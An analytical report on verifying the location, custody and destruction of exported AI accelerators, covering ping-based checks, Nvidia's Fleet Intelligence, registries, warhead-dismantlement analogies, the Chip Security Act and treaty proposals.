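Delay-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That requires keeping the total unexplained delay below about a third of a millisecond. Even then, the method could not reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, so it cannot replace checking that a particular server is in its declared rack.

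Knowing only which country a chip is in would still help US enforcement. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the export control bureau, BIS, had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let BIS set aside chips that were very likely still where they should be. This matters because its resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

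### Copied keys and silent chips

The bound applies to whatever holds the device key. If someone copied the key to a cheap computer near the trusted server, that computer could answer on time no matter where the accelerator was.

A long-distance relay is easier to detect. Forwarding each challenge from Johor to Hainan, for example, would add about 20 milliseconds, well over the test's 5-millisecond limit.

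Requiring the chip to do a hard calculation as well as sign would help against copied keys only if the calculation were short enough that a detour of a few milliseconds stood out, yet too hard for an ordinary computer to finish in time. A calculation that takes two seconds leaves plenty of time to send the work to the real accelerator and return the result. No published test appears to have demonstrated such a calculation for AI chips.

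Most smugglers would not go to this much trouble, because they could disconnect the chips or block the messages at a firewall. The verifier would then see only that some chips had stopped responding. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break, sit in a warehouse, or run on a network that the operator keeps off the internet for security.

A very large number of chips can be in storage at once. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stored in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. None of them could have responded to a ping while they were in boxes.

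### CSET's comparison

The most extensive comparison so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published at CSET in October 2026. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings

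Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough.

Security can outweigh a large difference in precision. IAPS reports that GPS is accurate to roughly 3 to 100 meters and timing methods to 10 to 1,000 kilometers. But it also reports that someone can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment, so GPS's precision is of little use if the host might falsify the position.

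The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still said that pings had serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads.

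Rough arithmetic makes the result plausible. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or about $1 per chip if it covered a million chips. In the example of a large on-site inspection, testing 2,392 accelerators in 299 servers cost about $183,000 in idle machines and restarted jobs, or $76 per accelerator, not counting inspectors' pay. At these prices, pings would find as many diverted chips per dollar as a perfect inspection even if they exposed only one in 76. This leaves out the cost of investigating chips that don't respond, which could easily exceed the cost of the ping servers.

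The ranking holds across more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, but the simulation's designers chose those assumptions. The large number of scenarios is therefore no substitute for observing how smugglers respond to a real system.

The finding also does not cover cases in which a host defeats pings completely, for example with copied keys, while inspectors still find some missing chips. Inspections would then detect more chips per dollar, because pings would detect none. Inspections never came out ahead in the simulations, so none of the simulated scenarios can have had that outcome.

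Such an outcome is unlikely with ordinary smugglers but a real possibility with a state. CSET set out to help BIS enforce export controls, so its ranking should not be applied to a treaty without a new model. IAPS similarly thinks that pings combined with a central registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state opponents, but that technologically advanced states could still manipulate the timing.

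Unlike a reseller, a government can have a national laboratory try to extract keys, and it may control the country's internet providers. Through them, it could delay every message by 20 milliseconds and blame congestion. That would loosen each fiber bound by 2,000 kilometers, and the check could no longer distinguish diverted chips from those that had stayed in place.

Under a treaty, the inspector could install a trusted server inside the data center and connect it to the accelerators with a short cable. This would avoid the slow public network, but someone would have to protect the server from the host. It would need a sealed case, a unique identifier and regular visits, much like the equipment in a warhead inspection. Even then, the host could keep undeclared chips elsewhere, which the inspector would not know to ping.

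### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025 as a tool for customers, already does part of this work. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. The company describes it as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized locations.

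Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center accelerators, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which models it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refuses.

Older chips may be a problem. Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 also has a device key, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated timing-based verification on H100s. The obstacle for H100s may therefore be software support more than hardware.

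A dishonest operator that installs the software and holds the results can hide the chips it sold by installing the software only on the ones it kept. BIS could catch this only by comparing the chips that responded to the check with an independent list of those that Nvidia and the server makers had shipped. Nvidia has said it will also continue to verify shipments at customers' sites.

### Is a requirement feasible?

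The debate over the Chip Security Act is partly about whether the government could require remote location checks for all exported AI chips, although the bill as drafted would also accept inspections or company attestations. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

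Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had replied "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story.

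Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since it is one side's memory of a private conversation and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports the main point. Nvidia evidently thinks location software works well enough to require its foreign customers to use it.

The industry association's word "untested" may still be right in a narrower sense. Running a tool on 100,000 chips whose owners mostly cooperate does not show how it would perform on millions of chips, including old ones, or against owners trying to fool it. A trial in which a well-funded team tried to make a chip in one country appear to be in another would provide useful evidence, but no such trial appears to be public.

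Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little without context. For example, an accelerator in Singapore might be serving a US company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

The scale argument is weaker against pings than against real-time tracking, because checking once a day or once a week would be enough to notice that a chip was gone. The point about context is stronger, and has become more important. A US rule issued on November 16, 2026 bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, as McGuire (2026) explains in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A chip can now be in the right building while its use breaks the rules, which neither pings nor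 seals can detect.

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but said that no company could stop it alone. In McGuire's view, the hearings illustrated the risks of leaving export control enforcement to private companies.

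### Privacy and security

Some critics fear that location checks would let the US government watch foreign data centers. Supporters answer that a ping needs to carry very little information. Timing methods that use the security module already built into a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

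These answers are reasonable for a single ping, but regular pings would also show when chips were running, when they went offline, and roughly when they moved. A company might consider that commercially sensitive, and a state that wanted the secrecy of buddy tags would probably object. The trusted server could withhold the times and report only whether each chip was close enough to its declared site, but the host would then have to trust the people who ran the server.

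Critics also fear that the mechanism would become a backdoor, and compare it with the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that let the government read people's messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip contained special decryption keys and that location checks need nothing similar. The reply is correct about the design, because signing a random number does not give the verifier access to the chip's work. But any extra software that accepts outside messages can have bugs, and operators that isolate their clusters would have to open a connection or use a trusted server on site.

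The worry about remote shutdown is harder to dismiss. A ping cannot turn off a chip, but IAPS suggests that regulators could later combine location checks with "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location they could not verify. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill requiring a license to operate advanced accelerators. A chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. A foreign buyer could therefore accept all the assurances about the current proposal and still worry about later ones. CSIS also asks whether built-in controls would damage global trust in American technology.

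### Pings, seals and inspections together

The verifier can use pings to check a server's location during the years it is running, but has to rely on seals while it is in a crate. The registry should therefore record each chip's status as well as its location, so that the verifier knows what evidence to expect. No published scheme appears to combine these methods in exactly this way.

| Recorded status | Routine evidence | Reason for an alarm |
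|---|---|---|
| Crated or in storage | Intact seal, movement record | Broken seal, late arrival, or any reply to a ping |
| Running and connected | Regular pings | Silence, or replies that become much slower |
| Running on an isolated network | Trusted server on site, chassis seal | Silence, broken seal |
| Failed or under repair | Fault report, repair record | Part not returned or accounted for |

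If a crated chip replies to a location check, someone must have opened the crate, even if the seal looks perfect, because the chip needs power and a network connection to answer. The time a chip spends in each status also needs a limit. Otherwise, a smuggler could report a server as in storage and leave it in that category for years. For example, the buyer could have 30 days after delivery to connect the server, and would have to show an inspector the sealed crate to get more time.

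Pings can also greatly reduce the number of checks inspectors need to make. Suppose that exporters have shipped a million accelerators and that smugglers have diverted 1,000, which they keep offline. Another 20,000 do not respond to pings for innocent reasons. If inspectors chose at random from the whole million, they would need 2,995 perfect checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. If they chose only from the 21,000 that do not respond, they would need 62.

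Inspectors should still visit some of the chips that always reply correctly to pings, because a host with copied keys could send correct replies for missing chips. An on-site test with the server isolated could reveal that those chips are gone.

Pings would not expose a false fault report, because they would stop exactly as expected.

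## Repair, resale and destruction

An owner can hide a working chip by falsely reporting it as faulty, resold or destroyed. An inspector therefore needs evidence before closing a chip's record.

Once technicians dismantle a warhead, inspectors track the sealed containers of its parts instead. They can close the warhead's record when the containers' records account for everything that was inside it. Inspectors still need evidence that the object taken apart out of their sight was a real warhead.

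### Evidence in a warhead's steel

*Non-nuclear Component Signatures for Warhead Dismantlement Confirmation* (Marleau, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for that evidence in brackets, bolts and other ordinary parts. The United States already sends most such parts to landfill or recycling, so inspectors could examine them without entering the dismantlement area.

The method works because a warhead's nuclear material gives off neutrons, which make some atoms in the surrounding steel radioactive. The activity *A* of each radioactive product is:

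*A = Nσφ(1 − e^(−λt₁))e^(−λt₂)*

Here *N* is the number of atoms that can capture a neutron, *σ* measures how readily they do so, *φ* is the neutron flux, and *λ* is the product's decay rate. The part spent time *t₁* in the warhead and *t₂* outside it. The inspector compares two products in the same piece of steel, which cancels out the flux, so nobody has to reveal where in the weapon the part was.

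Manganese-54 has a half-life of 312 days and stops building up after about four years, while cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years and keeps building up for about 26. The ratio of manganese-54 to cobalt-60 after 20 years in a warhead is therefore about a quarter of the ratio after one year. Cobalt-58, which has a half-life of 71 days, can be used to tell whether the part came out of the warhead recently.

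Sandia tested the idea on three steel disks placed around a neutron source for about half a year. The ratios gave roughly the right exposure time, although one of the two computer models predicted about twice as much cobalt-58 as the team measured. The team then measured a stainless steel bracket from a dismantled weapon and concluded that it had spent at least a decade near nuclear material.

This is promising, but the evidence comes from one bracket. Two ways of analyzing the same measurement gave manganese-to-cobalt ratios of 0.10 and 0.28, and the team compared them with a disk of similar but not identical steel. Sandia National Laboratories' *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* (2025) describes plans for more measurements at the Y-12 weapons plant and a proposal for others at Pantex.

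Marleau and colleagues consider it implausible that someone could fake the signature, because a short exposure to a stronger source would give different ratios. But a host could remove a genuine bracket during maintenance and keep the warhead, so the method still needs a chain of custody from the dismantlement area to the detector. Inspectors could follow whole parts or, if the shapes are secret, shredded metal.

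An accelerator leaves no comparable trace in the parts around it. After five years of use, a heat sink from an H100 looks much like one from another hot chip. The processor's own circuits slow down slightly with use, but the amount depends on temperature and voltage, and nobody can measure it in a pile of fragments. Inspectors therefore have to identify an accelerator before anyone destroys it.

### Retiring an accelerator

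Baker proposes "elimination inspections" to stop a host from reporting that it melted chips it kept. Inspectors would watch the destruction, supported by unattended surveillance equipment. He does not set out the steps, so the procedure below is an extrapolation.

1. The operator reports the accelerator as retired and stores it under seal. It still counts toward any limit. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.
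2. The inspector identifies the accelerator. If it works, the inspector challenges its device key with the server isolated. If it doesn't, the inspector compares the board and package with reference pictures taken at the factory.
3. The inspector opens a random sample of packages to check that they contain the right processor and memory stacks.
4. Two inspectors watch a technician drill through the processor and every memory stack.
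5. The inspectors count the drilled packages into a shredder and weigh what comes out.
6. Both sides sign a certificate listing each identity, the date and the method. The inspectorate then revokes the device key and closes the record, and the host returns any buddy tag.

The physical comparison in step 2 matters because a host can make a good chip seem dead, for example by damaging its power supply. Comparing the chip with a photograph the inspector already holds does not depend on the chip or its software. Retirement is also the one time when the operator has little reason to refuse a destructive test. The inspector can remove the heat sink and photograph the package underneath, which would be unacceptable on a working server. This photograph is useful only if someone also photographed the package before the heat sink was attached.

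Weighing the fragments is a weak check by itself. Suppose 1,000 packages weigh 100 grams each and the shredder loses up to 0.5% of the material as dust. The inspector could not distinguish 500 grams of lost dust from five missing packages. Counting whole packages as they enter the shredder is more accurate, and weighing the fragments then helps confirm that nobody took any packages out of the machine.

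### Drilling, shredding and melting

The methods differ in what they leave for an inspector who arrives later. These judgments are also extrapolated.

| Method | What an inspector can confirm afterwards | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling by software or a blown fuse | Which accelerator it is | Whether someone can reverse it |
| Drilling | Which accelerator it is, and that its processor and memory are broken | Little, if the hole goes through every part that matters |
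| Shredding | Total weight, and that no piece is large enough to work | Which accelerators the pieces came from |
| Melting | Weight and composition of the metal | Whether accelerators went into the furnace at all |

Melting destroys chips most thoroughly but leaves the least evidence. Drilling is the better first step because a second inspector can recount the drilled packages months later. After that recount, a recycler can shred and melt them without anyone watching closely.

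The agreement must also specify which parts to destroy. Baker recounts that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile under START I. A similar dispute could arise over memory stacks, which a workshop might remove from a failed accelerator and reuse. Scher and colleagues would ban the salvage or resale of any component without permission, but they leave the approved methods of destruction to an unwritten annex.

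### Two shortcuts

#### Storing chips until they are obsolete

Baker suggests that a mandatory storage period could replace elimination inspections, because the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the time the host disposed of them. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips need racks, cooling and networks to run, so it is easy to check that a stack of them on a table is not running.

It is hard to know how long to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* cites an unnamed Google architect's estimate that accelerators last one to three years in heavy use. But the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge ran for nearly seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, reports that Titan's 18,688 accelerators lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing, and that many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted more than three. Chips in a dry storeroom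 would wear out much more slowly than those in use.

Obsolete chips can still be dangerous. If a new accelerator does the work of four old ones, 40,000 old ones can match 10,000 new ones, though they use more electricity. A state excluded from the market might accept the higher electricity cost.

Long storage also creates a second site to guard. If a data center replaces a fifth of its 100,000 accelerators each year and has to store the old ones for five years, the storeroom will eventually hold another 100,000. The inspector would have to check seals and identities there for the whole period.

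Storage protects against false scrap reports because the host has to produce the chip whenever the inspector asks. This fails if the host can leave a dead chip in place of a working one. Storage is therefore useful until an inspector can come, but it is a poor substitute for destroying the chips.

#### Destroying the tag

According to DeLand and colleagues, Fetter and Garwin suggested that watching the destruction of a weapon's tag could reduce the need to watch the destruction of the weapon itself. Any weapon the host secretly kept would then be untagged and illegal.

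Giving up tags works best for a permanent reduction. If a host gives up 1,000 tags and gets no new ones, it is allowed 1,000 fewer accelerators, and keeping the untagged ones at declared sites is risky. But hosts usually replace their accelerators. A host could report 1,000 as scrapped, destroy their tags, receive 1,000 new accelerators with new tags, and move the old accelerators to a secret building. It would then exceed its limit by 1,000, and every declared site would look correct.

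This trick becomes more useful the longer the old accelerators keep working. Revoking a device key has the same weakness, because a chip with a revoked key can still do calculations. For export controls, destroying the tag is counterproductive, because a smuggler wants the authorities to stop looking for the chip.

### Failed and returned units

Failures are the best cover for diversion because inspectors expect them and don't know how many to expect. Published rates vary widely, partly because they count different events. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 accelerators at Meta. Faults in the accelerators or their memory caused about 32% of them. With eight accelerators per server:

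*2.3 × 0.317 × 365 / 8,000 ≈ 3.3% a year*

Meta had 148 accelerator failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. The combined failure rate was about 9% a year. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten driver-reported accelerator faults in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 newer B200s. The table scales these rates, and the replacement rate used earlier, to a site with 100,000 accelerators.

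| System | Event counted | Annual rate | Events at 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputing center | Accelerator replaced | 0.45% | 450 |
| Meta, about 32,000 accelerators | Training interrupted by an accelerator fault | 3.3% | 3,300 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Accelerator or memory failure | 9% | 9,000 |
| Lablup | Fault reported by the driver | 13% | 13,000 |

Only the first row counts replacements. Many of the other faults needed no new hardware. The recommended response to all ten of Lablup's faults was to restart the software, reset the accelerator or reboot the server. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites a ByteDance study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures and a smaller study in which restarting resolved 73%.

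Suppose the true replacement rate is 0.45%, but the operator claims 2%. It reports 2,000 accelerator failures a year instead of 450 and sells the 1,550 that did not fail. After five years it has sold 7,750. If it claims 9%, it can sell 8,550 a year and pass Baker's lower limit for a serious violation, 10,000 chips, in about 14 months.

An inspector could recognize the excess from statistics if the true rate were known, but rates change with each generation of chips. At a known rate of 0.45%, random variation would rarely take the total above about 500 and could not plausibly explain 2,000. *Leto* cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per accelerator on H100s as on the older A100s. Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17% of product sales to 0.90% during 2025, according to Warranty Week (2026). Those percentages compare dollar amounts, not numbers of chips,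 and cover other products too, but the increase suggests how fast a normal rate can change.

The inspector should therefore ask for the failed accelerators themselves. Under a simple rule, the operator would get a replacement only after handing over the old unit, and a unit nobody could produce would count as missing. The operator would then need 1,550 dead accelerators to stand in for the ones it sold. It might buy dead ones cheaply, or solder dead packages onto the original boards so that the boards matched their pictures. Checking the packages would expose either substitution. If 100 of 2,000 returned units were substitutes, an inspector who checked 59 at random with a perfect test would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

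Many faults disappear after a restart, so a returned unit that works on the inspector's test bench is not evidence of cheating. The inspector should record it as working and send it back into service or to destruction.

Accelerators also leave the site when they are returned for repair. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, found that repair times depended mainly on the schedules of outside servicing companies. A long absence may therefore be innocent, so each return needs a sealed box, a deadline and a confirmation from the depot. Baker suggests that data centers and warehouses hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them, so that they can't always claim that a chip chosen for inspection has just left. The same rule would suit repair depots.

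### Resale and disposal

A working accelerator can have several owners before anyone scraps it. Proposals differ on who must report a sale and when.

| Proposal | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Producers, sellers and resellers | At each transfer |
| US notification rule | Exporters | Within a month of starting the transaction |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The government | At least 14 days before the move |

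*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would hold the latest recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. This would give each seller a reason to report the sale promptly and check the buyer. It would have little effect on a shell company with no assets, which could accept responsibility and then close.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes the US proposal. A month is long enough for a crate to reach China before BIS hears of the sale, so this rule would help investigators more than it would prevent diversion. Scher and colleagues would also require the treaty's technical body to approve each move, even within a country, and let inspectors watch. That is much safer but would be slow for brokers who sell a few servers at a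 time.

For export controls, it would make sense for both the seller and the buyer to report each sale. The seller would name the buyer and list the accelerators before shipping them, and would stay responsible for them until the buyer had connected them and their device keys had been verified. If the buyer never confirmed the sale, that would trigger an inquiry while the evidence was still recent. If an owner went bankrupt, the seller's duty would pass to whoever sold the equipment for the owner's creditors.

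Little is published about what AI data centers do with old accelerators. Data center operators commonly hand retired equipment to specialist disposal companies, which erase or shred the storage drives, resell what still works, and recycle the rest. The owner may receive a certificate of destruction listing serial numbers. These certificates exist mainly to show that customer data is gone. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, so there is less reason to shred an accelerator than a drive. A working accelerator is also worth much more to a reseller than to a recycler.

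A disposal certificate is weak evidence that an accelerator no longer exists, because the owner pays the company that issues it and someone can copy the serial numbers from a list without seeing the chips. Inspectors could still build on existing practice by licensing some of these companies, installing cameras over their drills and shredders, and visiting without notice to open a few of the packages waiting for destruction.

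## Records, authority, scale and cost

Later inspectors can account for a repair, sale or witnessed destruction only if it is recorded in the registry, which links each identifier to an owner, a location and a custody history. Most proposals for tracking AI chips call for a registry but give little detail on how it would work, so the design below is extrapolated from the checks described earlier.

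### What a registry must hold

The registry needs one entry per accelerator, because boards, servers and racks change while the accelerator stays the controlled item.

| Information | Who enters it | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, public key, reference pictures | Manufacturer, with an inspector if one is present | Factory count |
| The board, server and rack it sits in | Whoever assembles or repairs them | Signed parts list |
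| Owner and current holder | Seller and buyer together | Two signatures, then a reply from the device key |
| Site and status | Operator | Seals, pings, repair records |
| Result of each check | Inspector | Signed replies, photographs |
| Closure | Inspector only | Destruction certificate |

Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry in the registry. If an operator enters the wrong rack number, it should add a correction and leave the original entry visible. The registry should also keep what an owner declared separate from what an inspector confirmed. Otherwise, a declaration copied from one form to the next for three years starts to look like something an inspector confirmed.

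Two signatures on a sale are weak protection when the seller's staff and the buyer are working together, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A sale in the table therefore also requires a reply from the device key at the new address.

Permission to read the registry can be much narrower than permission to write to it. An operator needs to see only its own entries. A repair depot needs only a yes or no when it asks whether a particular board is missing. Inspectors need the list for the site they are visiting, and investigators need the history of a suspect chip. A complete map of the world's accelerators would be useful to thieves, competitors and military planners, so very few people should be able to see it, and the registry should log every search they make.

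### Finding gaps without seeing inventories

In a treaty, even those few people may be too many. The parties would want to know whether any chips are missing without learning how many each company has. A standard cryptographic tool, the Pedersen commitment, makes this possible. To commit to a count *x*, an owner picks a secret random number *r* and publishes:

*C = gˣhʳ*

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from *C*. The random number hides the count, and the owner cannot later claim a different one. Multiplying the commitments of several owners gives a commitment to their total:

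*C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(x₁+x₂+x₃) h^(r₁+r₂+r₃)*

The owners use a separate protocol to add up their counts and random numbers without showing them to each other, and publish only the two totals. Anyone can then check the totals against the product of the commitments.

Suppose a factory has made 100,000 accelerators and inspectors have watched the destruction of 2,000, so 98,000 should remain. Three owners hold 50,000, 30,000 and 13,000, but only their total of 93,000 is published. This shows that 5,000 are missing without revealing any owner's count.

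The calculation does not show who lost the 5,000 accelerators. An owner could also hide the gap by claiming 5,000 that it does not have. Owners should therefore make a separate commitment for each site. When an inspector chooses a site, the owner must reveal the count there and produce the chips.

Two owners might also declare the same chip. Comparing digests of serial numbers would reveal the duplicate, but it would also reveal the other serial numbers on the list, because a laptop can compute digests for 20 million known serial numbers in less than a minute and look for matches. An independent office could instead compute the digests with a secret key, so that duplicates would still match but registry staff couldn't recover the serial numbers. Several governments could each hold part of the key.

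This is more than export enforcement needs, since a government can simply order its own exporters to name their customers.

### Who should keep the record

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working registry. It already produces location records for BIS audits, and it is free and open source, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Martin also quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who worries about another layer of compliance for honest customers but would adopt the tool if it helped them get approved. Only governments can grant licenses, so they can offer a strong incentive to adopt such a tool.

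| | Company record | National registry | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | The company's own | All brands under that country's law | All brands in member states |
| Power to demand answers | Contracts, refusal to sell | Licenses, fines, prosecution | Whatever the treaty grants |
| Main conflict of interest | Its customers are the suspects | May spy on or favor particular firms | Members may block inquiries |
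| Readiness | Partly running | Could start under existing agencies | Does not exist |

Nvidia has tried to reduce its conflict of interest by creating a chief compliance officer who will report to the board as well as to Huang, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. That helps, but Nvidia would still keep the evidence of its own sales. BIS could get shipment records separately from server makers and compare them with Nvidia's.

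A US registry would be hard to extend to a rival. In July 2025, CSIS recounts, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government with such suspicions is unlikely to register its chips in an American database or accept that database as proof of how many it owns.

A compromise could follow the model of nuclear inspections, in which states keep the accounts and the IAEA checks them. Each country could run a national chip registry and send an international body cryptographic commitments to its entries, revealing individual entries only when inspectors chose a site.

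National registries could also come first. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors of civil nuclear programs began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers governments can expand quickly.

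### The Chip Security Act

No US statute appears to require companies to verify where an AI chip is after delivery, but the Chip Security Act would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls, approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement by the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (R-MI).

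The committee's text would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Rehman counts about four options, including periodic on-site audits and ping-based location checks. Commerce would choose among them, and a single option would be enough. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) also lists legal attestations as a possibility, so the bill's requirements could range from signed statements to a worldwide system of ping-based location checks.

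Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, compared the deadlines with those in the version of May 2025:

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Require reports when a check fails or someone tampers | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish studying better mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require the better mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

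If the bill became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms could remain optional until December 2027 and better ones until the end of 2030. These are the latest permitted dates, and the Commerce Department could move faster. Many accelerators now on sale could be scrapped by the end of 2030.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". If an operator can predict an audit, it can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, or borrow equipment to replace what is missing. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by adding random or short-notice visits to their scheduled ones. The objection is a good one, since the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly staged replicas for an audit they knew was coming. More scheduled audits would not fix the problem, because an operator could prepare for each of them.

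The wording dates back to at least July 2025, when a draft on the House Rules Committee's website put periodic on-site audits first on its list. It would still let Commerce order random visits, because "periodic" does not have to mean regular. Commerce could therefore fix the weakness through its own rules, without another vote in Congress.

The bill would allow Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip, but would not require it to. Rehman thinks it should, partly because the records might later help verify a treaty. Without the records, BIS would have audits and pings but no complete list to compare them with.

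#### The defense bill

Supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to the bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, so his was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

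As of December 4, there was an agreement to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill (the NDAA), but congressional leaders had not released the final text and the bill was not yet law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good.

The final version may differ from the committee's. Faisal describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring. An amendment that Huizenga offered to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. If the final version keeps that order, companies could wait longer for the first requirements.

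### Treaty proposals

Export controls apply to chips that depend on American technology or pass through countries willing to cooperate. Limiting China's own chips, or America's, would require a treaty. Four of the proposals mentioned earlier would track chips, but for different purposes.

| Proposal | Purpose, in its authors' terms | Role of chip tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Test whether states could verify rules on large-scale AI training | States report every cutting-edge chip, and inspectors examine random samples |
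| Secure Chips Agreement | A non-proliferation treaty for AI | States without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A "Compute Pause Button" to stop the training of dangerously powerful systems | Manufacturers declare output to an international registry |
| Scher and colleagues | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence | Larger clusters stay in monitored facilities, and a technical body approves moves |

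The registry's purpose determines how complete it has to be. The Secure Chips Agreement could begin with new exports and still do some good, because its main sanction is refusing to sell more chips. A pause button needs a more complete registry, since any missing chips could still be used for training after everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues set the strictest requirement, because under their limit of 16 H100-equivalents even two missing servers are a concern.

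No government appears to have raised any of these proposals in negotiations. Baker expected states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a relatively low priority when he wrote. He thought this could change as the risks became more pressing.

### Warheads and accelerators in numbers

The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads and, by Epoch AI's count, 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or nearly 1,700 chips per warhead. If all the chips were in racks of 72, there would be about 280,000 racks, or 23 per warhead. Having fewer items to track is one reason to make the rack the controlled item where a treaty allows it.

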